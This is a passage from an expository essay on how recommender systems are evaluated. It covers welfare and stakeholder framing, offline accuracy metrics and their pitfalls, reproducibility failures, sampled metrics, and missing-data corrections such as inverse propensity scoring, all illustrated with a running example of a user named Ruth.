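Across the whole stock, the chance that she finishes a clip is an excellent proxy for benefit, with a correlation of about 0.83. Yet the ten clips she is most likely to finish are the ten that harm her. The example is contrived, and without the compulsive clips the same proxy would select only good ones. Whether a modest proxy is enough therefore depends on which clips rank highest, and that can't be determined from a high average correlation.

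An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender objected more bluntly in a forum discussion about aligning such systems with users' interests. The engineer didn't know what "aligned" could mean in practice or how anyone would measure it, but was certain that people would prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a random selection. The engineer considered the systems already aligned in that basic sense.

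A personalised home page is much better than a random one, which would be hard to explain if logged behaviour carried no information about what people prefer. So the most sweeping doubts about whether recommenders track preferences at all can't be right. But the comparison is between whole feeds, so it doesn't show that any particular item was right to recommend, and random selection is a very weak baseline. The comparison also doesn't address the claim about reasons. Another participant in the discussion had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the participant wanted. For someone in that position, a random feed might be better because it is dull enough to close.

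The same participant proposed a higher bar, that users should be better off because the system exists at all. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, turn this idea and a stricter one into formal tests. They study recommendations of places to go, where a visitor has spent the time and petrol whether or not the place disappoints. The net utility $U$ of an outing is its benefit minus the cost of the journey. A recommendation passes their two tests if

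$$\Pr[U \ge 0] \ge \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[U^{*} - U] \le \varepsilon$$

The inequality on the left requires a sufficient chance, $\alpha$, that the outing is no worse than staying at home. The one on the right limits expected regret, where regret is how far the outing falls short of the best alternative, $U^{*}$. If a famous restaurant across town is worth 8 and the journey subtracts 5, its net utility is 3, so going there is better than staying at home. If a nearby café is worth 6 and the journey subtracts 1, its net utility is 5, so choosing the restaurant gives a regret of 2. When no option passes the chosen test, the system can abstain and let people decide for themselves.

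Uğurel and Yabe describe the second comparison as one with what people would have found on their own, but their formula uses the best activity available anywhere, which is a much higher standard. They also test the rules on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe how a real person's evening would have gone without the recommendation. Still, they add the option of recommending nothing, which the feeds discussed so far lack because they always rank something first. If Ruth's feed could show only items that were better than going to bed, it would sometimes show her nothing.

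### The same knife, four purposes

Jannach and Adomavicius list ten purposes a recommendation can serve for consumers and nine for providers. Helping users find relevant items, the purpose usually assumed, is only one of the ten for consumers. If Ruth looks at a kitchen knife in an online shop, the right item to show next depends on which purpose the shop has in mind.

| Purpose | A suitable item |
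|---|---|
| Show alternatives | Another knife of about the same size |
| Show accessories | A sharpening stone |
| Remind her of something she considered earlier | The knife she looked at last week |
| Sell items with high margins | The shop's own set of knives |

The sharpening stone is useless as an alternative, though it is a good accessory. Evaluators who judge only whether it is a "good item" therefore lack the information they need, which is whether it was recommended as an accessory or as an alternative.

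To prevent this, Jannach and Adomavicius propose starting with goals and working down to metrics. In their example, a music service wants more revenue from loyal customers, so the purpose of its recommender is to keep people renewing their subscriptions. It might do that by helping them discover new artists, so the software's task is to find artists a listener doesn't know but would like. The service chooses metrics last, such as novelty, accuracy and the number of renewals in an A/B test. Each link between these steps is an assumption that could turn out to be false. For example, listeners might enjoy the new artists but still cancel their subscriptions.

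Consumers and providers can also want different things from the same task. On a film site, the viewer may want good recommendations for a satisfying evening, while the company may want them to increase viewing hours. The conflict is sharper when a shop promotes high-margin goods, because customers may assume that it recommends the most relevant or popular items. They then buy worse products than they would have chosen otherwise, and may eventually become dissatisfied with the shop.

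### Several parties at once

Milano and colleagues divide the stakeholders in a recommendation into users, providers such as musicians and hotels, the system itself (meaning the platform's interests), and society. Some of their interests conflict sharply. A dating site may lose a customer by finding them a perfect match. A new film with no ratings may be a poor choice for the first person who sees it, but that person's reaction improves everyone else's recommendations. A shopper may want the cheapest product and not care about its packaging, although packaging from many purchases creates a problem for society.

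Their account of Spotify shows that a recommendation can affect people who never see it. As they describe its royalty system, Spotify pools subscriptions and divides the money among artists according to their share of all streams. Suppose Ruth and Ivan each pay €10 and Spotify takes no cut. Ruth plays 100 tracks, all by one harpist, and Ivan plays 900 tracks by famous bands. The harpist receives 10% of the €20, or €2, although Ruth paid €10 and listened to nobody else. If a recommender gets Ivan to play more hits, the harpist earns even less.

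This approach draws heavily on neoclassical welfare economics, as Milano and colleagues acknowledge. In that tradition, people's choices reveal their preferences, and their welfare consists in having those preferences satisfied. A social planner can then compare outcomes by how much welfare they produce. Milano and colleagues think recommenders act as social planners because they direct attention and therefore income. They adopt the framework for practical reasons, not as a complete account of ethics. It leaves out rights, for instance, so a leak of private data would count only for its effect on people's welfare.

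Judging recommendations by users' preferences raises old problems. Those preferences may be incoherent, they may depend on how the options are presented, and the recommender itself may have shaped them. A user may not even be one person. The software treats a family that shares a Netflix account as a single user, whose tastes belong to no actual person, so satisfying them may not benefit anybody. In *Evaluating recommender systems*, Milano calls this the individuation problem and pairs it with the aggregation problem, which is that there may be no neutral way to compare the interests of different parties.

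Milano and colleagues reply that systems designed only around the user face the same objections about preferences, and hide the conflicts with other parties. A shop that favours its less popular products is already serving its own interests, and an explicit model at least makes this visible. This is a persuasive case for the multi-stakeholder approach over the user-only one, but it doesn't answer Khosrowi and Beck, whose complaint applies to both. Adding up four parties' satisfied preferences can't establish that satisfying any of those preferences was good for the party that held it.

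Adding up also requires weights. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write social welfare as an average of individual utilities $u$, each multiplied by a weight $w$ that somebody chooses:

$$\text{welfare} = E[w \, u]$$

They then point out that maximising accuracy is a special case in which a correct prediction is worth 1 to everyone and all the weights are equal. Suppose 90 users mostly watch cooking and 10 are learning languages. One model predicts correctly for 85 of the cooking viewers and 2 of the learners, and another for 78 and 8. The first model is more accurate, with 87 correct predictions to 86. If each learner counts double, the second model scores higher, by 94 to 89. An engineer who picks the more accurate model has therefore favoured the cooking viewers over the learners, perhaps without noticing.

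One option is to let the people affected choose the weights. Stray and colleagues recommend social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, as a way of thinking about such trade-offs. They warn that people may misreport their preferences to get a better result, and that every procedure involves value judgements, since someone has to decide what goes to a vote. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) want users, creators and others to help design systems meant for social good, including choosing their goals, instead of only taking part in user studies. This would make the choice of weights more legitimate, but it wouldn't show whether Ruth should watch the clip, because a fair vote on how much her interests count is not evidence about what her interests are.

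### Right for whom, and for what?

Like "relevant", "right" needs to specify for whom and for what purpose. Recommending the shop's own set of knives may be right for the shop, as a way to raise its margins this month, and wrong for Ruth, who needs one sharp knife. These judgements don't contradict each other. We also need to name the alternative, since watching the ramen clip may be better than watching a random clip but worse than sleeping.

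A claim that a recommendation is right for a particular person or purpose can still be false. If Ruth already owns a sharpening stone, another one is a bad accessory for her, whatever the shop's purposes are. Specifying whom a recommendation is right for doesn't settle what the shop ought to do when its interests conflict with Ruth's, which remains an ordinary moral question. But it does make it easier to notice when a shop presents what is right for itself as right for the customer. Shops and feeds often put their selections under a heading such as "Recommended for you", where "you" is the person whose interests are at stake. If the shop put the knives there for their profit margin, and they don't suit Ruth, the heading is false even if she buys them.

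## What do accuracy metrics measure, and what do they take for granted?

Researchers rarely ask users whether a recommender works. In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, Jannach and Bauer (2020) examined 117 papers on recommenders from two major artificial intelligence conferences in 2018 and 2019. Over 92% relied entirely on offline evaluation. Even at the recommender field's own conference, which invites research on users, almost three in four papers relied on it alone.

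### The held-out test

Offline evaluation usually means a held-out test. Suppose a platform has a log of the clips that Ruth and thousands of other people watched to the end. Engineers hide some of each person's finished clips, perhaps a random fifth or only the latest one, and train the recommender on the rest. The recommender then scores and ranks every clip missing from Ruth's remaining record, including the hidden ones. The engineers convert the hidden clips' positions into a number for each user and average those numbers over all users.

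An older version of the test uses star ratings and needs no sorting. The program predicts each hidden rating, and the engineers measure how far off it was, usually by root mean squared error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\hat r_n - r_n)^2}$$

Here $r_n$ is a hidden rating, $\hat r_n$ is the prediction and $N$ is the number of hidden ratings. Because the errors are squared, one error of two stars adds as much to the sum as four errors of one star.

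A low RMSE doesn't guarantee a good list. Suppose Ruth would give one film 5 stars and another 4. A program that predicts 4.4 and 4.6 has an RMSE of 0.6 but puts the films in the wrong order, while one that predicts 3 and 2 has an RMSE of 2 but gets the order right. Amatriain, Castells and colleagues made this objection when they introduced a 2012 workshop on evaluation. They argued that users receive lists of items, not rating values, so a measure of accuracy should be based on which items the system selects.

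Ranking metrics do this. Let $L_k$ be the first $k$ items in the list and $R$ the set of items that count as relevant, which in this test means the hidden ones. Precision is the share of the list that is relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant items that made it into the list:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|L_k \cap R|}{k} \qquad \text{recall@}k = \frac{|L_k \cap R|}{|R|}$$

Neither changes if a relevant item moves from fifth place to first. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, does change, because it gives less credit to items further down:

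$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{rel}_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(k,|R|)} 1 / \log_2(i+1)}$$

The term $\text{rel}_i$ is 1 if the item at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the highest total any ordering could reach, so a perfect list scores 1.

Suppose the engineers hid two clips that Ruth finished, and the program returns this list:

| Rank | Clip | In the hidden part of Ruth's log? | Credit if relevant |
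|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spanish lesson | No (her feed never showed it) | 1.00 |
| 2 | Ramen broth | Yes | 0.63 |
| 3 | Football highlights | No | 0.50 |
| 4 | Card tricks | No | 0.43 |
| 5 | Knife sharpening | Yes | 0.39 |

Precision is 2/5, or 0.4. Recall is 2/2, or 1. NDCG is (0.63 + 0.39) / (1.00 + 0.63), or about 0.62, which looks mediocre because the program ranked a clip with no recorded reaction first.

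But suppose Ruth would have loved the Spanish lesson. Then three clips in the list are relevant, the true precision is 0.6, and the true NDCG is (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.39) / (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50), or about 0.95. A rival program that puts the ramen broth first and the knife sharpening second, and leaves out the Spanish lesson, gets a perfect NDCG of 1 on the log, but its true NDCG is 1.63 / 2.13, or about 0.77. The test therefore scores the rival much higher, even though the first program made the better list.

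NDCG also depends on a choice of how quickly credit falls with rank. First place gets 1.58 times as much credit as second place under the logarithm, and exactly twice as much under average precision, another common metric. Neither ratio is based on observing how far down the list Ruth looks.

### From a score to a claim about a person

A score of 0.62 measures how well a list matches a log. An engineer who uses it to judge how well the list would serve Ruth has to assume that she found the recorded items relevant. *Evaluating Recommender Systems: Survey and Framework* (Zangerle and Bauer, 2022) reports that evaluations based on implicit feedback usually assume that an item someone consumed was a good choice and that everything else is irrelevant. But people leave clips running while they cook, and software may record a skip when a listener has only closed the music app.

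As the Spanish lesson shows, a test that treats unrecorded items as irrelevant counts as a mistake any recommendation of a clip Ruth never came across. These false mistakes most affect programs whose recommendations differ from those of the older recommender that filled the log. Statistical corrections can adjust for how often the older system showed each item, but *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) points out that they can't correctly evaluate relevant items a user never had the chance to see.

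RMSE also assumes that the stars are evenly spaced. Said and colleagues cite a 2011 blog post in which Xavier Amatriain objected that ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank items but don't measure the distances between them. Suppose Ruth gives 5 stars to films she would watch again, 4 to films she enjoyed and 3 to films she switched off. Predicting 4 for a film she would rate 3 wastes her evening, while predicting 4 for a film she would rate 5 does her little harm, but RMSE counts both errors equally. Precision and recall avoid this problem by dividing ratings into two groups, typically with 4 and 5 as relevant and 1 to 3 as irrelevant. But that treats a 3 as equivalent to a 1, which is another assumption about distance. Ruth also might not give the same film the same rating next month.

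The test also uses past choices as the standard for a good recommendation. Said and colleagues argue that researchers usually test whether a model can find the items users somehow found already, not whether it can find better ones. If Ruth spent last week watching ramen clips she now regrets, a program would get a perfect score for predicting exactly those clips and no credit for suggesting a documentary she would have preferred.

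A choice can be good and still not worth predicting. Jannach and Bauer give the example of a shop that recommends something the customer was going to buy anyway. The prediction is correct, but the shop gains little and may lose the chance to sell something else. Similarly, recommending famous sights scores well on accuracy metrics because visits to them are easy to predict, but *Point of Interest Recommendation* (2025) notes that travellers who want to see them probably don't need a recommender.

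Finally, precision, recall and NDCG credit each item regardless of what else is in the list, the same assumption that causes trouble for the probability ranking principle. If the hidden part of Ruth's log contains five nearly identical ramen clips, a list of those five scores 1 on all three metrics. But Ruth finished the five clips on five different nights, and the list would show her all of them at once.

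### The Netflix Prize and the case against accuracy

The best-known test of this kind was the Netflix Prize, which opened in October 2006. To win the million dollars, a team had to predict customers' ratings with an RMSE at least 10% lower than that of Netflix's own program, Cinematch. Cinematch's RMSE was about 0.95 stars, so the target was about 0.86. A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in 2009.

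Parra and Sahebi (2013), in *Recommender Systems: Sources of Knowledge and Evaluation Metrics*, credit the contest with drawing many people into the field, and suggest that it may be connected to the start of the field's main conference in 2007. They also think the contest led researchers to concentrate on accuracy while it ran and to neglect qualities such as novelty and diversity.

While the Netflix Prize was still open, Communications of the ACM published a post about what "better" recommendations should mean. If Netflix wanted to tell customers how much they would like any film, accuracy across all films was a sensible aim. But the quality of a page that shows ten films depends mainly on the predictions for the highest-ranked films. A program could win the prize by making more accurate predictions about films that nobody would be shown, because nobody would like them.

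It is also hard to say whether a tenth of a star matters. Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues had already asked, in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, whether users would notice a change of 0.01 in a system's error. After the prize, Konstan and Riedl observed that small changes in error do little to improve people's experience. But the same improvement in RMSE can be noticeable or not, depending on how it is spread across ratings. A program could get from 0.95 to 0.86 by being slightly more accurate about every film, which hardly anyone would notice, or by eliminating two-star errors on about 4% of ratings, which some customers would surely notice.

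In April 2006, six months before Netflix announced its prize, McNee, Riedl and Konstan argued in *Being accurate is not enough* that the field's narrow focus on accuracy was misguided and even harmful, because the recommendations that score best on standard metrics are sometimes not the most useful. They wanted evaluation to start from users instead.

Fourteen years later, Jannach and Bauer found much the same focus and called it a McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary who is said to have relied too heavily on easily collected numbers during the Vietnam War. They describe a culture of chasing leaderboards, in which researchers try to beat other algorithms by a few percent, usually without a theory or a specific hypothesis. In their view, recommendation differs from translation or image recognition because a more accurate prediction doesn't necessarily make a more effective system.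 They cite several studies in which offline results poorly predicted how well an algorithm worked in practice.

They still accept that predicting relevance is an important part of any successful recommender, and they mention complex models that have worked well on real platforms such as YouTube. Their figure of 92% shows how rarely researchers check whether better scores help anybody, but it doesn't show that the scores are uninformative.

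### Do the metrics at least put systems in the right order?

A metric can also serve the more modest purpose of comparing systems. An NDCG of 0.62 may mean little by itself, but a program that scores 0.70 on the same data should be better at predicting what people did. Researchers have often got even this comparison wrong, for reasons unrelated to what is good for users.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach collected 18 papers, published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, that proposed neural networks for making recommendation lists. They tried to rerun the experiments, writing to the researchers for missing code or data and waiting 30 days for a reply. They succeeded with only seven. They then added simple methods for comparison, known as baselines. One recommended the most popular items to everyone. Others used nearest neighbours,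 much like the calculation that predicted Ruth's response to a Spanish lesson from Ivan's and Joan's. They tuned each baseline by trying 35 settings.

Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. On data from the review site Epinions, one network placed the hidden item in its top five 42% of the time, while recommending the same popular items to everyone succeeded 54% of the time. The seventh network beat the simplest methods, usually by 10% to 20%, but it didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer follow-up, reran 12 neural methods and found that simple ones could outperform 11 of them.

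The main cause was that researchers had compared their networks with weak or badly tuned baselines, often other neural networks, but some had also made plain mistakes. In two cases, the published code used the test data to decide how long to train the network, so the reported score was the best of several attempts on the test. In another case, a network beat every baseline by a huge margin on film ratings, but the test set that came with the code contained far more ratings of popular films than a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the paper described, the network did no better than recommending the most popular films.

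This problem lies more in research practice than in the metrics, since Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used the same metrics to expose it. But sometimes a metric does put systems in the wrong order. Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes a lot of computation, so many researchers rank the hidden item against a small random sample of other items, often about a hundred. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2020) showed that this shortcut can reverse the order of systems, however many times a researcher repeats the test.

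Krichene and Rendle illustrate the problem with three imaginary recommenders and a catalogue of 10,000 items. Each recommender ranks one hidden item for each of five users. Average precision here is one divided by the item's rank, averaged over the five users.

| Recommender | Ranks of the hidden items | Average precision, whole catalogue | Average precision, 99 sampled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
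| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

Recommender C is the only one that puts anything where a user would see it, and on the whole catalogue it scores ten times as high as the others. With sampling it comes last. If an item's true rank is $r$ in a catalogue of $n$, a randomly drawn item has a probability of $(r-1)/(n-1)$ of standing above it. With $m$ draws, the item's expected rank in the sample is therefore

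$$1 + m\,\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

With 99 draws, the expected rank in the sample is about 1.98 for an item at rank 100 and about 1.01 for an item at rank 2. Both items end up near the top of the sample, even though someone who looks at ten recommendations will see the item at rank 2 but not the one at rank 100.

The same thing happened when Krichene and Rendle tested real algorithms on film ratings. Sampling would have led a researcher to pick the worst recommender as the best. They suggest corrections, the simplest of which scales the sampled rank back up before applying the metric. These help but make the results vary more between runs, so they mainly advise against sampling. Sampling also affects the work on weak baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues kept each paper's own test procedure, and Krichene and Rendle list three of their seven papers as examples of sampling. For those three, it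 is uncertain whether the simple method or the network would do better on the full catalogue.

Researchers now know about these problems. Bauer, Said and Zangerle, in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, report on a seminar of 41 specialists in May 2024, where Neil Hurley remarked that the choice of metrics and their settings can seem arbitrary. A year later, Said and colleagues found that researchers' practice had changed less than their awareness. Precision, recall and NDCG have largely replaced RMSE, but researchers still mostly optimise for historical data. In one review of research on evaluation from 2017 to 2022, 32% of papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. These figures are a few years old, but they come from papers specifically about evaluation, so ordinary papers are unlikely to have done better.

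Said and colleagues report some progress. Researchers share more code, and more of them test which part of a new method produces the gain. New platforms make it easier to run experiments with real users, though few researchers use them consistently. Evaluation packages can still give significantly different results for the same algorithm with matching settings, and the variation from their defaults is sometimes larger than the improvement a paper claims. Large language models add a new difficulty because they can memorise common test datasets. If a model has already seen the ratings in training, hiding them no longer tests whether it can predict them.

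### What the tests are good for

Held-out tests are inexpensive, and a student without access to a platform can run one. Other people can repeat them, which allowed Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues to check claims that would otherwise have been accepted. Zangerle and Bauer note that researchers can rarely repeat a study with human participants for a substantially different set of algorithms.

The tests are also good at catching failures. If a catalogue has 10,000 clips, a random ordering puts a given hidden clip in the top ten 0.1% of the time. A program that puts it there 20% of the time has learned something about what people watch, while one that stays at 0.1% over thousands of users is almost certainly broken. Otherwise, it would have to keep finding clips people would love but have never come across, while missing the ones they are known to have finished.

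This defence works for large differences in score, but most differences on leaderboards are small. If two programs score 0.62 and 0.64, a few unseen Spanish lessons could explain the gap. A sensible engineer might therefore use the held-out test to discard the worst candidates, then try the rest on people rather than assume the top scorer is best.

### Novelty and diversity

Many researchers have responded to the criticism of accuracy by measuring other qualities as well. Zangerle and Bauer recommend reporting several complementary metrics, because a system that improves on one may get worse on another. Diversity is usually the average dissimilarity between pairs of items in a list:

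$$\text{diversity} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \text{sim}(i,j)\bigr)$$

Here $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two clips on the same subject have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A list of five ramen clips then has a diversity of 0. A list of three ramen clips and two Spanish lessons has a diversity of 0.6, because six of the ten possible pairs are mixed. If the log contains only ramen clips, changing the first list to the second raises diversity from 0 to 0.6 but lowers precision from 1 to 0.6, so someone who looked only at precision would call the change a mistake.

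Engineers can calculate diversity without knowing how Ruth reacted to anything, so gaps in her log don't affect it. For the same reason, a high diversity score doesn't show that a list is good. Five random clips on five subjects get the maximum score. The score also depends on how the engineers define similarity, and the characteristics in a database may not be the ones Ruth cares about. Zangerle and Bauer cite a study in which the diversity users perceived didn't always match the diversity of the items.

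Novelty is commonly defined either as the share of recommended items that are new to the user or as a measure of how few people know the items. Measuring the first from the log means assuming that Ruth knows only the items it records, although she may have seen the documentary on television. The second doesn't require guessing what Ruth knows, but a clip may be obscure because it is dull. A related measure, coverage, is the share of the catalogue that the system ever recommends. It matters a good deal to the people who make the clips, but it is little help in judging whether Ruth got a suitable one.

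Serendipity is the most ambitious of these measures because it is meant to capture pleasant surprises. One version compares a system's list with that of an ordinary baseline recommender and counts the items that are both unexpected and relevant. In an offline test, an item again counts as relevant only if it appears in the hidden part of the log. If the Spanish lesson would have delighted Ruth because she had never seen anything like it, it is unlikely to appear there, so the measure would count it as a failure.

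## What can past behaviour show about items the user never saw?

Ruth has never reacted to a Spanish lesson because her feed has never shown her one. If chance had decided which clips she saw, her other reactions would still be a fair sample of her tastes. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when, given the observed values, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Recommendation logs rarely meet this condition. The system mostly shows Ruth clips it expects her to finish, and she chooses which of them to watch or rate. Clips she would dislike can be left out at either stage, so her log overstates how much she likes clips in general.

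### Chosen songs and random songs

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) measured this effect among listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's internet radio service. Listeners could rate songs from 1 to 5 as they played, and their ratings influenced what the service played next. In August and September 2006, the researchers invited listeners to a website and asked each to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a thirty-second clip of each. The main analysis covers 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten songs on LaunchCast.

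Listeners gave the random songs ratings of 4 or 5 many times less often than they did the songs they had rated while listening. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both in the survey and while listening, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so the survey hadn't simply made people harsher.

The listeners also answered questions about their habits, and 65% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Marlin and colleagues then used 400 of the participants to estimate how likely a rating of each value was to appear in the service's database.

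| Opinion of the song | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that the database holds the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hate) | 78% | 1.4% |
| 2 (don't like) | 64% | 1.1% |
| 3 (neutral) | 37% | 2.7% |
| 4 (like) | 73% | 6.3% |
| 5 (love) | 94% | 22.5% |

People say they rate songs they hate almost as readily as songs they love, yet a song they would rate 5 was 16 times as likely to have a rating in the database as one they would rate 1. Unless people badly misjudge their own habits, most of that gap probably comes from which songs the service played them.

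The gap affects prediction. When Marlin and colleagues trained a model on the ordinary ratings and tested it on the random songs, its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. Building the chances in the last column into the model cut the error to 0.71. Making the first model more complex improved its fit to the ordinary ratings but made it slightly worse on the random songs, so an engineer with only the ordinary ratings would have thought the model had improved. Letting the model adjust the chances as it learned from the ordinary ratings worked better than leaving them out, but the error was still well above 0.71.

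### Weighting by the chance of being observed

Pollsters routinely correct samples like this by weighting the responses. If they reach one young person in ten and one old person in two, they count each young respondent ten times and each old respondent twice. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea, which statisticians call inverse propensity scoring, to recommenders. An item's propensity is the probability that the log contains the user's reaction to it.

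Suppose there are $n$ clips, and $y_i$ is the rating Ruth would give clip $i$ if she saw it. Let $O_i$ be 1 if the log contains that rating and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the probability that $O_i$ is 1. The corrected average divides each recorded rating by its propensity:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{O_i\,y_i}{p_i}$$

Only $O_i$ depends on chance, and its expected value is $p_i$, so

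$$E[\hat R] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i\,y_i}{p_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

The propensities cancel, leaving the true average over all $n$ clips, including the ones Ruth never saw. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over all the logs that chance might have produced. The proof needs every $p_i$ to be known and greater than zero. It also works if $y_i$ is the error of a prediction or the value of a recommended item, so engineers can correct accuracy metrics in the same way.

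Now suppose Ruth would rate 500 clips 5 and another 500 clips 1, so her true average is 3. The log captures each 5 with probability 0.2 and each 1 with probability 0.02. On average it will contain 100 fives and 10 ones, and their plain average is 510/110, or about 4.6. With the correction, each five counts 1/0.2 = 5 times and each one counts 1/0.02 = 50 times:

$$\frac{100 \times 5 \times 5 + 10 \times 50 \times 1}{1000} = \frac{2500 + 500}{1000} = 3$$

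Without the correction, an engineer can also pick the wrong program. Schnabel and colleagues built a complete table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, so that they knew every true value, and then revealed a realistically lopsided sample of about 5% of it. One program wrongly predicted 5 stars for some films worth 1. Another wrongly predicted 5 stars just as many times, but for films worth 4. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the order because the sample included very few of the one-star films that the first program got wrong. The corrected estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

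### What the correction costs

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any particular log. In Ruth's case, about ten ratings have to represent 500 clips, and the number of ratings varies by chance. If each clip is rated or not independently of the others, the corrected average has a standard deviation of about 0.27. The plain average has a smaller standard deviation, about 0.11, but it is centred on the wrong value.

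If the chance of observing a 1 is lowered to 0.002, the log will contain one such rating on average, with a weight of 500, and more than a third of the time it will contain none. With 100 fives in the log, the corrected average is 2.5 if there are no ones, 3 if there is one and 3.5 if there are two. The corrected average therefore rises when the log contains more evidence of dislike, which is absurd. Dividing by the total of the weights instead of the number of clips removes this problem but introduces a small bias.

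The problem gets much worse when engineers evaluate whole lists. They weight each logged list by the probability that the new system would show it, divided by the probability that the old system would. There are over nine billion ways to fill five places in order from 100 items, so the old system's probability of showing a particular list can be tiny and the ratio enormous. Engineers usually cap these ratios. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, examined a real comparison at the advertising company Criteo and found that the cap had to be below about 100 to keep the estimate steady, but above $10^{23}$ to guarantee a small enough bias. Capping also reduces the credit given to lists that the new system shows much more often than the old one, which are the reason for building a new system.

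A platform that picks items at random with set probabilities can record the propensities, but often users choose for themselves and engineers have to estimate the propensities. The estimates don't need to be perfect. If an engineer thinks that Ruth's ones have a 0.04 chance of reaching the log when the real chance is 0.02, the corrected average is 2.75, which is much closer to the true average of 3 than the uncorrected 4.6 is. Schnabel and colleagues made their estimates progressively worse in simulation and found that the correction never did worse than making no correction.

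The correction also worked on real data, cutting the mean squared error of predictions for the Yahoo! songs from 1.89 to 0.99. In a second test, 290 people shopped for a coat in a mock online store, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Here the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. For the songs, the researchers estimated the propensities using some of the random ratings, which most platforms don't have. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes checking propensities for selection and exposure as an open problem. Whether Ruth comes across a clip may depend on something nobody recorded, such as a friend's remark.

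If the propensity is zero, the method fails because there is no rating to multiply. Suppose Ruth's feed will never show her the 500 clips she would rate 1. Her log would look the same if she would rate them all 5, but her true average would then be 5 instead of 3. Any claim about how she would rate those clips has to be based on other evidence, such as how similar they are to clips she has seen or how similar she is to people who have seen them.

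### Position and exploration

A clip can appear on the page and still go unseen. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) reports that most people on the Netflix home page use recommendations from the first five titles of the first five rows. As a result, well-placed items collect more reactions than equally good items further down, a tendency called position bias.

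The effect of position on clicks is easier to correct than other kinds of selection, because the platform controls the order. *Causal Learning for Socially Responsible AI* (2021) describes a method that shuffles rankings and counts the clicks at each position. If shuffled clips get clicks 10% of the time in first place and 2% of the time in fifth, quality can't explain the difference, so a click in fifth place should count five times as much as one in first. This assumes that position affects only whether people notice an item. If people also trust items more because they are at the top, some of the extra clicks come from that trust and the weights will be wrong.

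Shuffling is a mild form of exploration, which means showing items partly to learn how people react to them. A stronger form reserves some places for items the system would otherwise leave out. This gives unseen items the known, non-zero chance of being shown that the proof requires, but users then have to see some items they may not want.

Suppose one clip in 20 is a random pick from a stock of 10,000, and Ruth sees 100 clips a week. She finishes half of her usual clips and a tenth of the random ones, so the five random clips mean she finishes two fewer clips a week. That loss seems small, but she gains little from it. She would wait 2,000 weeks on average, or about 38 years, for a particular Spanish lesson to come up. With a million users like her, the platform would show that lesson 500 times a week. It therefore learns a good deal about the lesson from random picks but almost nothing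 about Ruth, and the clips she loses mostly benefit other people. Trying out kinds of clip instead of individual clips would serve her better, since her response to one beginner's lesson in any language might indicate how she would respond to the others. A bad random pick also does more harm on a site that recommends loans than on one that recommends noodles.

Offline tests are a poor way to judge whether exploration is worth it. An abstract in *Session 9* of RecSys, the field's main conference, reports an offline comparison of systems that learn as they go, in which a version that never explored was among the best on over 90% of the datasets. This may reflect the limits of the tests more than the value of exploration, because a test on old logs can't measure what a system would have learned from unusual choices.

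### Would she have watched it anyway?

Even if engineers knew how Ruth would react to every clip, they still wouldn't know which ones she would have watched without a recommendation. The effect of a recommendation is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose these are the chances that Ruth watches two clips today:

| Clip | If her feed shows it | If it doesn't | Difference |
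|---|---|---|---|
| Next part of a ramen series she follows | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Spanish lesson | 30% | 1% | 29 points |

A system that ranks by the chance of watching picks the ramen, while one that ranks by how much a recommendation raises that chance picks the lesson. Ranking by effect isn't always better, because showing Ruth the ramen also saves her the trouble of looking for it. But a company that takes credit for every recommendation she watches will greatly overstate what it has done for her. Researchers can't observe Ruth's same evening both with and without a recommendation, so they have to compare different people.

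Zielnicki and colleagues did this for Netflix with data on about two million American users over five weeks in early 2025. Their model treats each day as a choice between roughly 7,000 titles and watching nothing:

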